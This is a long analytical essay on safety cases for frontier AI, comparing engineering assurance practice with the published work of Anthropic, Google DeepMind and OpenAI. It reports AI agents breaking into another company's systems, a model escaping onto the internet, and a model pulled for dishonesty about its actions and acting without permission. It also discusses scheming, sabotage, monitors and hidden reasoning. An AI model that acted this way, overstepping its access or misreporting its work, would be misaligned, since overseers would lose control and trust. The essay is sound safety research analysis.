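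| Deceptive alignment | Training, for example through debate, makes the model's stated reasoning more faithful | Faithfulness rose by X% |
| Deceptive alignment | Researchers understand better when the model knows its situation | Fewer than X% of examples showed signs that the model knew it was being tested |
| Deceptive alignment | Monitoring after release detects unfaithful reasoning | The monitor was X% accurate compared with human reviewers |

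The diagram does add something to the sketches. It puts training, release and monitoring under the same claim, so a reviewer can see whether a developer relies on only one stage. It gives two published definitions of deceptive alignment, and the developer must choose one. A marker beside the list of hazardous events shows that the developer must argue separately that the list is complete and relevant. That argument requires a search for hazards, which many AI papers leave out.

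The weak point is the step from the evidence to the word "sufficient". Suppose that filtering halves the number of harmful answers, from 20 in every 1,000 requests to 10. Someone who makes 200 requests would then get two harmful answers on average instead of four, so the filtering may not hinder them at all. Accuracy can mislead too. If one conversation in 10,000 contains unfaithful reasoning, a monitor that never raises the alarm is 99.99 per cent accurate. (The figures in both examples are invented.) The diagram includes no argument about how large each X must be or why. Feakins and colleagues had criticised the cyber template for a similar gap, though other parts of that template are more careful, with pass marks and separate claims about the quality of the tests.

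They present the diagram as a basic illustration and plan to build on it, so it would be unfair to judge it as a finished case. They also note that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case written in GSN, according to evidence from 2014. This shows that engineers find the notation practical, although Haddon-Cave was wary of it.

The text of their paper gives a more useful example of how engineers think about the risk that remains. A developer can't remove every dangerous fact from the training data, so it trains the model on human ratings of its answers. Some harmful answers still get through, so it also teaches the model to reason about written safety rules before answering. Someone with the authority must then accept the remaining risk, including the new risk that training on human ratings may make the model more sycophantic. Engineers expect safety measures to create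 hazards of their own, which a safety case would miss if it listed only the original dangers.

### Three ways for assurance to fail

Bloomfield and Rushby describe themselves as outsiders to AI research and development, though they have written about assuring AI software since 1988. They examine company safety frameworks and the commitments developers made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, so their criticisms apply only indirectly to the safety case sketches. They think AI assurance could fail by addressing the wrong risks, using inadequate techniques, or failing to explain its claims to the public and others who rely on them.

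On the first, they say the Seoul commitments concentrate on malicious people using very advanced future systems. They also worry about AI that is only fairly good, which could put people out of work, do their jobs badly and fill public life with mediocre information. Small harms can become intolerable at scale. If a mistake hurts one user in a million, a product with 200 million users will hurt 200 people.

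AI safety researchers can reasonably reply that they study catastrophes and leave these harms to others. But Bloomfield and Rushby also object that nobody explained how the worst cases were chosen, and this reply doesn't answer that. Nuclear engineers have to justify their choice of the worst events that a plant must withstand, such as the largest credible tsunami. An AI developer could similarly explain why it tests for a novice with $30,000 rather than a trained chemist with $1 million.

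Their second concern is that red-teaming and similar tests give very low confidence, and that developers respond to problems by adjusting the same model. They compare this to a fox guarding a henhouse. They would rather put a simpler, well-understood "guard" around a component that nobody fully understands. For example, a reactor's protection system can monitor temperature, pressure and flow, and act when any of them leaves the safe range, without modeling everything inside the core.

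AI safety researchers have arrived at a similar idea in their control arguments. But a guard is most useful when checking a result is easier than producing it. A temperature limit is easy to check. Judging whether a chemistry answer would help a poisoner requires knowledge of chemistry, so in practice the guard is likely to be another AI model that nobody fully understands.

Bloomfield and Rushby want the people who deploy a system to know why it should be safe and under what conditions. Since a full case may be very long, they suggest that evaluators write a short statement of its main reasons and limits. They also find that people in AI are often not sceptical enough when they use assurance cases.

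Bloomfield and Rushby divide the engineering of a critical system into eight steps. Engineers describe the environment, say what the system should do, look for hazards, set safety requirements, check that these deal with the hazards, specify how the system will work, verify the finished product, and bring everything together in an assurance case. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the first five steps are difficult for a general-purpose model because its uses are open-ended. The next two are difficult because nobody understands in detail how the model works. This leaves only the assurance case, which is supposed to show that the other seven steps were good enough. They suggest working through some representative uses in detail, which would at least show where the method fails.

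### A safety case with the model inside it

The York engineers proposed a different way around the problem in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The argument weighs safety against other values such as fairness and privacy, connects technical claims to the people and organisations using the system, and starts from established safety practice.

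The safety case structure proposed by Habli and his co-authors has three layers. At the top is an ethical argument, which covers, among other things, whether some groups bear a system's risks without benefiting from it. Below that is a safety argument for each complete system, such as a vehicle or a hospital service. At the bottom are the arguments about the AI models, with separate modules for single-purpose and general-purpose models. Habli and his co-authors cite Anthropic's sketches and the paper on scheming as early material for the general-purpose module. They therefore treat this work as part of a larger case rather than rejecting it.

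Their hospital example best shows the advantage of starting with the whole system. Nurses in intensive care are supposed to have a written prescription before giving a drug, but in an emergency a doctor may approve the drug verbally and write the prescription later. An AI system that refused to proceed without an electronic prescription could delay urgent treatment. Testing the model alone would probably not reveal this problem, because the model would be following the rules.

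In another example, engineers could set definite requirements because they knew how the model would be used. The model runs on a satellite, where it detects wildfires and alerts the emergency services. The engineers identified two hazards, a missed fire and a false alarm. They required the alert service to locate a fire to within 200 metres, report it within three hours of its start and identify 95 per cent of the active fires in its images. It could raise no more than 52 false alarms a month, the average for the existing service. Requirements like these are hard to write for a chatbot, which may be used both to help with homework and to write software for a power company.

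Habli and his co-authors distinguish this "downstream" work from "upstream" arguments about what a model can do in isolation from any particular use. They say a model can't cause harm by itself. For a model to help someone make a biological weapon, that person must have bad intentions and the resources to act on its answers. This is a useful reminder to describe the attacker, as both the cyber template and the misuse example do. The debate sketch goes further and specifies the agent's working conditions, so it is hardly an argument about a model in isolation.

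The argument about what a model can do by itself is also weaker for agents than for chatbots, because an agent with access to a company's computers may not need a malicious user to cause harm. The York engineers' own approach can handle this if the developer treats its research department as the system and looks for hazards there. The developer would have to do this before there is any product, because a safety case written after a customer had chosen an application would come too late.

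### What the engineers' methods need

Some engineering methods depend on information that nobody has about frontier AI. Feakins and colleagues suggest adapting safety integrity levels, which set how reliable a safety function has to be. Suppose a chemical plant would explode once in 100 years without an automatic shutdown, and its owners will accept one explosion in 10,000 years. The shutdown must reduce the risk by a factor of 100, so it can fail at most once in every 100 times it is needed. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have capability levels that trigger safeguards, which look similar, but a developer can't work out how much its safeguards must reduce the risk because nobody knows how often a given model would cause a catastrophe without them.

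Testing alone can't show that a failure probability is very small either. Bloomfield and Rushby give one failure in a billion hours as an example of the standard for extreme risks. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one per billion hours, a tester needs this chance to be at most 5 per cent at that rate, which takes about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years on a single machine.

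A million copies of an AI model could together run for three billion hours in about four months. But estimating a failure rate from those hours assumes that the future will resemble the test and that testers will notice every failure. A new jailbreak can suddenly change the failure rate, and a model that is waiting for a better opportunity to cause harm would have a perfect record until it acted. More hours of testing would not help much with either problem.

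Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods may not transfer to AI, and expect that engineers would struggle to apply formal methods, which use mathematical proof, to large neural networks. They are more confident about practices that need little failure data, such as the hazard log, a running record of each hazard and who has to deal with it. A developer could start one now, using much of the information already in the evaluations and system documents that companies publish.

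The two groups already work together to some extent. Barrett and colleagues applied Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 to the cyber template, and AISI has said it plans to collaborate on safety cases for more advanced models. John McDermid, an assurance engineer at York, co-wrote *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* and, with many others, the 2025 International AI Safety Report. Despite his involvement, Feakins and colleagues criticise that report for repeating the advice about risk cases.

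## What AI companies have produced for real systems

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all committed to safety cases or something similar. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published documents that outsiders reviewed, and OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it had introduced safety cases. It is much harder to tell whether any company has released or held back a model because of a safety case.

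### Anthropic's move from affirmative cases to risk reports

By 2025 Anthropic had promised in its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to write an "affirmative case" about models that pursue goals their developers never intended. Anthropic would identify the most pressing risks from such models and explain how it had reduced them to an acceptable level. This would have been a safety case under a different name, because it had to conclude that the remaining risk was acceptable.

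Anthropic's three sketches from 2024 showed what parts of a safety case might look like for a hypothetical model. Its developers could no longer rule out that it could cause a catastrophe, deliberately fail capability tests, or undermine monitoring. They therefore couldn't use an inability argument, which claims that a model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, so the sketches used arguments that are harder to make.

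A year later, in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered whether models that people were already using might act on their own in ways that substantially contributed to a later catastrophe. They concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. They described the report as practice for duties that the policy might impose later. Two colleagues at Anthropic reviewed it, as did METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour.

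According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic's claim about sabotage risk covered internal and external use of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, as well as future models within a stated scope. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft and other material, which was more access than METR had in any of its earlier evaluations. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

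This was a fairly easy test of the process. Few people thought the models of mid-2025 were likely to cause a catastrophe, so the company and its reviewers were under little pressure to avoid an unwelcome answer. The models were also already on the market, so no release depended on the review.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0, built around regular Risk Reports. Researchers disagree about whether such reports are better than safety cases, but the reports are a weaker commitment in one respect, because the developer does not have to conclude that the risk is low enough. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic had also dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. A Risk Report that found high risk would therefore not automatically stop development.

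Outside review continued under the new arrangement. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of a sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected the public version to be updated to match the later one. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clear but thought more analysis would improve the report in places.

### One Risk Report against the parts of a safety case

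METR also reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report that covers AI systems that automate research and development. Such systems could advance dangerous technology, including more powerful AI, faster than people can manage. The section and its review are detailed enough to compare with a safety case.

In the section's top claim, as METR (2026) summarises it, Anthropic argues that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field is very low. The claim is specific about the models and the hazard but vague about the amount of risk. One reader might take "very low" to mean one chance in a thousand and another might take it to mean one in a million, and both could agree with the claim. Buhl and colleagues' illustration, by contrast, gave a figure that a reviewer could dispute.

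The claim's scope is also clear. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* (2026) notes that the claim doesn't extend to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. An engineer would expect a limit like this, but it also shows how quickly an AI safety case can go out of date, since Anthropic already had a model the argument didn't cover when METR published its reviews in May 2026.

METR had doubts about whether the evidence supported the claim. Some of it came from a survey, and METR's own research had shown that it is hard to get calibrated answers to similar surveys. People who use an AI system every day may still misjudge how much faster it makes them, and a larger survey won't correct the error if most of them misjudge it in the same way.

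METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before fully automating it. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a research team spends 80 per cent of its time on tasks that a new model can do almost instantly, and people still do the rest. The team would finish its projects about five times as fast, even though the model could not complete one alone. Evidence that a model cannot fully automate research would therefore not rule out a large speed-up.

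Both doubts are defeaters. The doubt about the survey weakens the support for the claim, and the doubt about partial automation is that the harm could happen in a way the argument missed. METR raised both in its updated review, which it wrote to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make, so the expected changes had not resolved them. The conclusion could still be right, since a reviewer can reject part of an argument and accept the claim for other reasons.

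METR's review was fairly independent. METR is not part of Anthropic or the team that wrote the report, and it saw material that the public did not. It published both its original review and the updated one, and recommends the original because it covers the report as METR received it. Publishing both makes it harder for a company to fix an argument quietly and then cite a favourable review of the corrected version. METR also promised a further review if the public version included any other changes that affected its opinions.

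METR's review had no visible effect on a decision about the model. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and METR reviewed the report as it stood on 27 April, so at most METR could persuade the company to improve the document. The section therefore looks like a partial safety case for one hazard, with outside review but no sign that a release depended on it.

### Google DeepMind's promise and its published case

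Google DeepMind has made the clearest promise to base releases on safety cases. It defines a safety case as an assessable argument that shows how the company has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level (Google DeepMind, 2025). These risks are associated with its "critical capability levels", the thresholds at which a model needs special safeguards. The company develops the safeguards and the safety case together, and a corporate governance body reviews the case. The company will make the model generally available only if that body approves, and it continues to update the case afterwards.

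On paper, this reaches the fifth degree of adoption. But company employees approve the case, and the promise concerns general availability, so it does not clearly cover internal use of a model. This gap is important if the hazard is a model that sabotages research before any customer sees it.

Google DeepMind has published at least one safety case, which argues that a model is unable to scheme. Stephen Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, including Robin Bloomfield, reviewed it using Assurance 2.0, a framework Barrett had earlier helped apply to the cyber template. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that they found new concerns that materially affected the scope of the case. It also notes that developers who write their own safety cases may have confirmation bias and conflicting incentives. Leveson raised the same objection to safety cases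 in other industries.

If a developer argues that a model can't scheme under certain conditions, someone has to check whether people will use it under those conditions. The review shows that assurance engineers can find such problems from a public document, but it doesn't show that Google DeepMind's own reviewers had missed them or that the company changed a decision as a result.

More recently, Google DeepMind wrote in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* that some safeguards would effectively reduce the risk to society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. This is true of some kinds of misuse, because an attacker could use a rival's equally capable model if it had no safeguards. But the qualification makes a safety case's top claim harder to word, because a company could show that its own model adds little risk while the risk to the public stays high.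 Companies could also use the qualification as an excuse for weaker safeguards.

The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises Google DeepMind for not saying when it would involve outside experts, what they would do or what information they would receive. Anthropic, by comparison, has said it will seek outside review of its Risk Reports under certain conditions. The commentary also objects that the framework distinguishes between "significant" and "severe" harm from weapons of mass destruction without explaining the difference. A reviewer checking a safety case against these thresholds would have to guess where significant harm ends and severe harm begins.

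### OpenAI after the incidents of 2026

OpenAI already had rules that tied releases to safeguards, though it did not call them safety cases. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) said that a model with "High" capability must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deployment. In May 2026, OpenAI announced a further framework to explain how its practices match new legal requirements, and the announcement did not mention safety cases (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* mainly covers released models, and internal use only in some cases.

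OpenAI's position changed after a series of incidents. In July 2026 its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the pause lasted two weeks and applied to the latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer while it tested its safeguards and gathered more evidence about the model's behaviour.

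In September a research model briefly got onto the internet through a misconfiguration, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* dates this to 2 September, although other reports say 20 September. OpenAI also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. California later sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said 80 incidents had shown a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

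In late September OpenAI cancelled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had done worse than its predecessor in tests of honesty about its own actions, and it sometimes went ahead with tasks without the user's permission. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes these reasons from a Wall Street Journal interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems. The decision shows that safety tests can stop a release at OpenAI. The explanation does not mention a safety case, so it is poor evidence that one is needed to stop a release or that OpenAI had one.

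In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It doubts that such cases can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because models develop complex new behaviour at each level of capability.

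The guidelines have three parts:

1. Technical safeguards. The developer explains how it trains the model to behave well, keeps it contained and monitors what it does.
2. Operational guidelines. These set out who challenges the safety case, who approves it and who is responsible if something goes wrong.
3. Investigations of misalignment incidents. The developer looks for the cause of a serious incident, tells affected outsiders as soon as possible and publishes its findings afterwards.

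The second part is the closest to what engineers would recognise as a safety case process. Bu Shuqing reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that someone from another team must write a dissent. The dissenter looks for flaws in the argument and assesses the risk separately, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the research lead or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

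A written dissent is similar to the "counter-cases" that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, and should reduce confirmation bias if the dissenter is free to be blunt about a colleague's project. The veto gives the head of safety the kind of power that the safety department had at Sellafield. The leaders responsible for a run also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews, which could make them more careful, or less willing to report that the case has failed.

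The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of a model inside or outside the company. This is almost the opposite of the emphasis on release that Feakins and colleagues criticised. OpenAI's recent incidents gave it good reason to start earlier, since a model can break into another company's computers before it is released.

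Mowshowitz thinks the list would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully implemented it, but doubts that it would be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also worries about listing risks one by one, which raises the York engineers' question of whether all the risks have been listed. He would like the board and technical staff to have vetoes too, because the current veto-holders all come from one level of management.

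According to Bu, OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them. It resumed training on 1 October, three days after publishing them, having tightened security and cut off internet access. It is unclear whether anyone had written a safety case for the resumed runs by then. In October, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Under the September guidelines, a new weakness that could invalidate a safety case should trigger a plan to pause the affected training. Outsiders cannot tell whether these vulnerabilities were serious enough to invalidate a safety case, or whether one existed.

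OpenAI had earlier said what should happen, but by 18 November it was describing what it had done. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it has "introduced new processes such as safety cases". A model must now pass one safety review to move from research to use by employees and another before public release, which extends the process well beyond training. But the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's judgements and a board committee may oversee them, which is less definite than the September vetoes.

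To place OpenAI firmly at the third degree of adoption, outsiders would need to see a case or a detailed account of one.

### Outside assessors at OpenAI

The assessments that OpenAI arranged with four outside organisations may eventually provide some of this. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the company describing them as "complementing our safety cases". METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will look for weaknesses in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training.

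Apollo Research's task is the most similar to reviewing a safety case. A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI assessing four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert oversight.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

The second and third claims depend partly on the fourth, because if a model could hide its reasoning, it would be much less reassuring that nobody had caught it. Apollo plans to publish its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it could not assess, so readers should be able to see which of the four claims has the weakest support.

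However, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, and that METR's assessment is narrower than the one METR proposed. The magazine is not a neutral observer, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. But Mowshowitz, who welcomed the agreements, also concluded that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

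Three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site and more material than they could read. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Reviewers of a safety case for a large training run would probably have the same difficulty, even if the company gave them full access.

On 30 November OpenAI again made recommendations, this time for the whole industry. It proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model. OpenAI said that its September pause had been costly and that common standards would let developers be careful without falling behind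 rivals. Google DeepMind raised a similar problem when it remarked on safeguards that only work if everyone adopts them.

### Meta and xAI

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Meta and xAI among the twelve developers with published safety policies. Their inclusion does not show that either company has written a safety case for any model or would have to write one.

Meta and xAI signed a White House accord in September 2026, along with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. OpenAI says it agreed under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls. If Meta and xAI did too, outsiders may learn more about them, but such an assessment need not include an argument that a particular system is safe.

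METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risks from misaligned AI agents used inside Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. xAI did not take part. METR wrote the assessment itself, which makes the companies easier to compare but means they did not have to set out their own arguments.

### What outsiders cannot see

Any safety cases that companies have kept private may be better than the public ones, or may have failed. If a chief scientist privately vetoes a training run, outsiders can't tell that anyone proposed it. They also can't tell how often a dissent changed someone's mind, or whether a company released a model over its reviewers' objections.

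David Robinson worked at OpenAI for more than three years, most recently as a safety transparency lead, and left because of its safety culture. He says the company tends to fix problems only after they emerge, and that AI companies work with far less redundancy and rigour than the nuclear and aviation industries. Tom's Hardware summarises his essay in *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*. His account criticises the culture in general and does not assess any particular safety case.

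Companies that publish more are also easier to criticise. METR could find gaps in Anthropic's argument because Anthropic shared it, and Barrett and colleagues could do the same for Google DeepMind. The table therefore partly reflects how much each company discloses.

| Company | Recommending | Sketching | Writing | Independent review | Deciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, in its earlier policy | Yes, three sketches in 2024 | Partly, in risk reports on particular hazards | Yes, by METR | Not shown |
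| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes, as part of its published work | Yes, at least one public case, about scheming | Yes, of the public case, by Barrett and colleagues | Promised in 2025 for general release, but not shown in practice |
| OpenAI | Yes | Partly, in guidelines on what a case should contain | Announced in November 2026, but quality unknown | Agreed with four assessors, but not shown for a safety case | Vetoes proposed and stage reviews announced, but no decision publicly tied to a case |
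| Meta | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | METR assessed its internal risks, but not a safety case | Not shown |
| xAI | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

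## What researchers say for and against writing safety cases

Some direct evidence of what AI safety researchers think about safety cases comes from a small inquiry Wehner published in January 2026. Wehner e-mailed researchers working on the method and quoted two replies, one from Joshua Clymer and one from an anonymous expert. The other opinions in the write-up come from papers and blog posts.

Two replies are too few to show what the field thinks, and people who work on safety cases probably favour them. The anonymous expert favoured them because companies want to release AI that may be unsafe and should have to explain why they think it is safe enough. Clymer was much less enthusiastic, although he led the first AI safety proposal for safety cases and worked on several of the sketches. His doubts are stronger evidence than an outsider's because he has little reason to play down his own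 work. Wehner would like companies to have to provide strong safety cases, but doubted that AI safety researchers should put more effort into them now.

Larger studies have covered related subjects. In spring 2023, Jonas Schuett, who later co-wrote the proposal with Buhl, and six colleagues sent 92 experts 50 statements about what AI companies should do. Fifty-one answered. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett et al., 2023) reports that 98 per cent of them agreed that companies should assess risks before releasing a model. Safety cases are not among the practices with the highest or lowest agreement.

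Agreement about risk assessment is not very informative here, because nearly all the people who disagree about safety cases would accept risk assessment. Schuett and his co-authors also suspect that their abstract wording raised the level of agreement. A smaller but perhaps more relevant result is that about a quarter of respondents answered "I don't know" to the statement about enterprise risk management, an established way for organisations to manage all their risks together. This was the highest proportion for any statement, which suggests that many AI experts did not know the methods of older industries well.

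For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. He asked what might prevent a catastrophe, which research would help most and what mistakes the community had made. He did not ask about safety cases, and they do not come up in his account of the answers. The closest suggestion was that AI needs a culture like that of nuclear engineering, with a process for deciding whether a new model is safe to deploy. Seven people stressed regulation, most often compulsory safety tests before release. The interviews ended a month before Clymer and his colleagues published their proposal, so the lack of any mention of safety cases is weak evidence about opinion today.

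Neither study shows how many AI safety researchers favour safety cases. The published opinions are more useful for understanding the arguments than for estimating how many researchers hold each view, especially since two of the main critics, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, work at Redwood Research.

### What a safety case costs and what its writers learn

Clymer told Wehner that he expected most of the value of safety cases to come from clearer thinking. In his example, a model turns hostile too rarely for tests to catch, then repeats the argument that turned it to all its other copies. To use invented figures, if a model turned hostile in one conversation in a million, a test of 100,000 conversations would miss this about 90 per cent of the time, but a product that handles 100 million conversations a day would run into it about 100 times a day. Clymer concluded that developers may need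 to use a variety of models that are unlikely to go wrong in the same way. He said he was thinking about this only because he had been considering how to write a comprehensive safety case.

He also thought that developers could already write comprehensive safety cases, but that publishing one was more work than it was worth. His advice to people who wanted to help was to join a company such as Anthropic and write safety cases, although he thought they would do more good there with ordinary safety research.

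Bowman (2025) says in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that Anthropic's pilot sabotage report took about six months and that the team had to talk to hundreds of people to produce roughly 60 pages. They spent most of the last several months gathering information, such as who would see it if the model did something strange, whom that person would tell and how quickly anyone would respond.

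The team had planned to make three arguments: the model was not capable of catastrophic sabotage, it did not intend any, and the company would stop it if it tried. None quite worked. Without monitoring, the model could already do "a lot of quite scary things". Bowman was fairly convinced that it had no hidden hostile aims, but the team couldn't rule out rare lapses. The monitoring needed for the third argument was incomplete. The team instead listed nine ways a model might take the first important step towards a catastrophe, and used a few dozen smaller claims to argue that each was unlikely.

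This is a problem for the published sketches, many of which rely mainly on one of those three arguments. Anthropic had worked on such safety cases for more than two years, including some for hypothetical models, but Bowman says that working with a real model changed the team's focus dramatically. For instance, they found that a file-permissions problem that nobody had been tracking affected the argument for two or three of the nine pathways. They also found that an interpretability method they had neglected could make part of the argument much stronger.

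Bowman's account supports what Clymer says about the work of writing safety cases more than what Clymer says about the work of publishing them. The team spent most of its effort finding out how the company operated, which it would also have had to do for a private document. Publication added the redactions and some of the work of arranging an outside review. It is harder to say whether the exercise was worth the effort, because nobody knows what the same people would have found in a six-month security audit.

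### Safety cases or risk reports

In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Greenblatt argues that writing a safety case can make researchers' thinking worse, because people who have to explain why a model is safe tend to look for reasons that it is. Leveson made the same criticism of safety cases in older industries. Greenblatt adds that the problem is worse at AI companies, because a company that would release the model anyway mainly wants the document to make it look good.

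He would rather companies published risk reports. Such a report would collect the evidence about catastrophic risk at the company, including:

- whether the company kept its safety commitments, and how well they worked
- incidents such as security breaches and models behaving in unintended ways
- interviews with employees about the risks they see now and expect later
- risks that the company does not have enough evidence to rule out.

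The report should give readers all the significant information the company has, but it need not assign a risk level. Independent reviewers would comment on the report, ask for more information and check whether the company had removed anything important. Ideally, outsiders with the same access as employees would write the report themselves.

Supporters of safety cases reply that this removes the developer's burden of proof. Suppose a developer runs 300 tests for sabotage and sees none. If the model sabotaged 1 per cent of tasks, the chance of seeing none would be only about 5 per cent, so the tests are fairly good evidence that the rate is below 1 per cent. But if it sabotaged 0.1 per cent of tasks, the chance would be about 74 per cent, so a developer that had to show a rate below 0.1 per cent would fail. In a risk report, the same developer could truthfully write that it had found no evidence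 of sabotage, and readers might take that as permission to go ahead.

The burden of proof matters more because companies control the evidence. A company that avoids looking for problems will find fewer of them, which helps it if critics have to demonstrate danger but not if the company has to demonstrate safety.

Greenblatt accepts that the burden should be on developers. But he expects that emphasising safety cases would in practice lead them to write bad ones, and that pointing out that a safety case was badly argued would not persuade anyone to take strong action. As a compromise, he proposes that developers include a safety case in the risk report, where outsiders could criticise it, and say openly when they can no longer make a convincing one.

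Much of this disagreement is about what happens when a developer fails to make an adequate safety case. The burden of proof is valuable if a regulator can stop the release when the argument is missing. Otherwise, the company has a strong incentive to submit a weak argument, and the evidence may be more useful without it. One reader commenting on *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* found it less clear how risk reports would fit into regulation. Another pointed out that companies would probably write safety cases only for new releases but could publish risk reports at any time, which is an advantage if the danger comes from a model used only internally.

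Who writes the document may matter as much as whether it is a safety case or a risk report. Greenblatt admits that a company could also play down its concerns in a risk report, which is one reason he wants outsiders involved. A safety case by an independent author would avoid some of the pressure to play down concerns, unlike a risk report by the company's own staff.

A document's name is also a poor guide to whether it is a safety case. Anthropic called its pilot a risk report because, according to Bowman, "safety case" suggests a rigour that AI safety does not yet have. Engineers in other fields can base their assessments on decades of failure statistics. Even so, Anthropic argued in the pilot that the risk was very low, which is more than Greenblatt would require, and Bowman describes the report as something close to a safety case.

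Other supporters say the argument in a safety case helps people coordinate. Lucas Teixeira and colleagues call safety cases "boundary objects" because basic researchers, applied scientists and policymakers can all use them without sharing a specialism. A security engineer can work on the claim that nobody will steal the model while an interpretability researcher works on the claim that it has no hidden aims, and both can see what depends on their work. For example, somebody in security might have known about the file-permissions problem at Anthropic, but the team recognised its importance only when they saw which arguments relied on those permissions. A list of evidence without the reasoning might not have shown that connection.

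### How safe a high-assurance case would have to be

Greenblatt's other main objection is that companies are unlikely to produce strong safety cases in time. His illustrative bar, set in early 2025, would require a company to show that its chance of causing an existential catastrophe over its lifetime was below 0.25 per cent.

Greenblatt chose this figure as a rough guess at when a company that faced no outside pressure could reasonably go ahead instead of waiting to make its AI safer. Waiting also has a downside if advanced AI could save lives, since about 0.7 per cent of people die each year. He was open to a higher figure of 1 per cent.

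The limit covers everything the company builds, so a company that expected to develop ten equally dangerous models could allow each one a risk of only 0.025 per cent, or one in 4,000. Greenblatt would prefer a single limit for the whole industry, because ten companies that each met their own limit could together be quite dangerous. Under an industry-wide limit, a company that made up a quarter of the industry would have to keep the risk from each of its ten models below one in 16,000.

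He was thinking of AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. If companies built it within four years, he thought they had less than a 20 per cent chance of making such a case. They would first need to protect the model from the most capable governments, even if those governments made stealing it a top priority. He doubted any company could do this in four years, particularly without badly slowing its own work.

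The developer would also have to deal with scheming. Greenblatt thought there was about a 15 per cent chance that the evidence would look good enough for him to put the probability of scheming at around 3 per cent. Even then, the developer would have to reduce the risk another twelvefold to reach the bar of 0.25 per cent. Control measures might provide some of that reduction, but he thought there was perhaps a 40 per cent chance that even a tenfold reduction, which would leave the risk slightly above the bar at 0.3 per cent, would be infeasible for a company trying to stay competitive.

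These numbers are one researcher's judgement, and Greenblatt says that estimates of scheming depend heavily on people's prior beliefs. The calculation is still useful because it shows how much favourable evidence would be needed to rule out scheming. Greenblatt thinks that even someone who started out two to four times more optimistic than he did could not rule it out with confidence.

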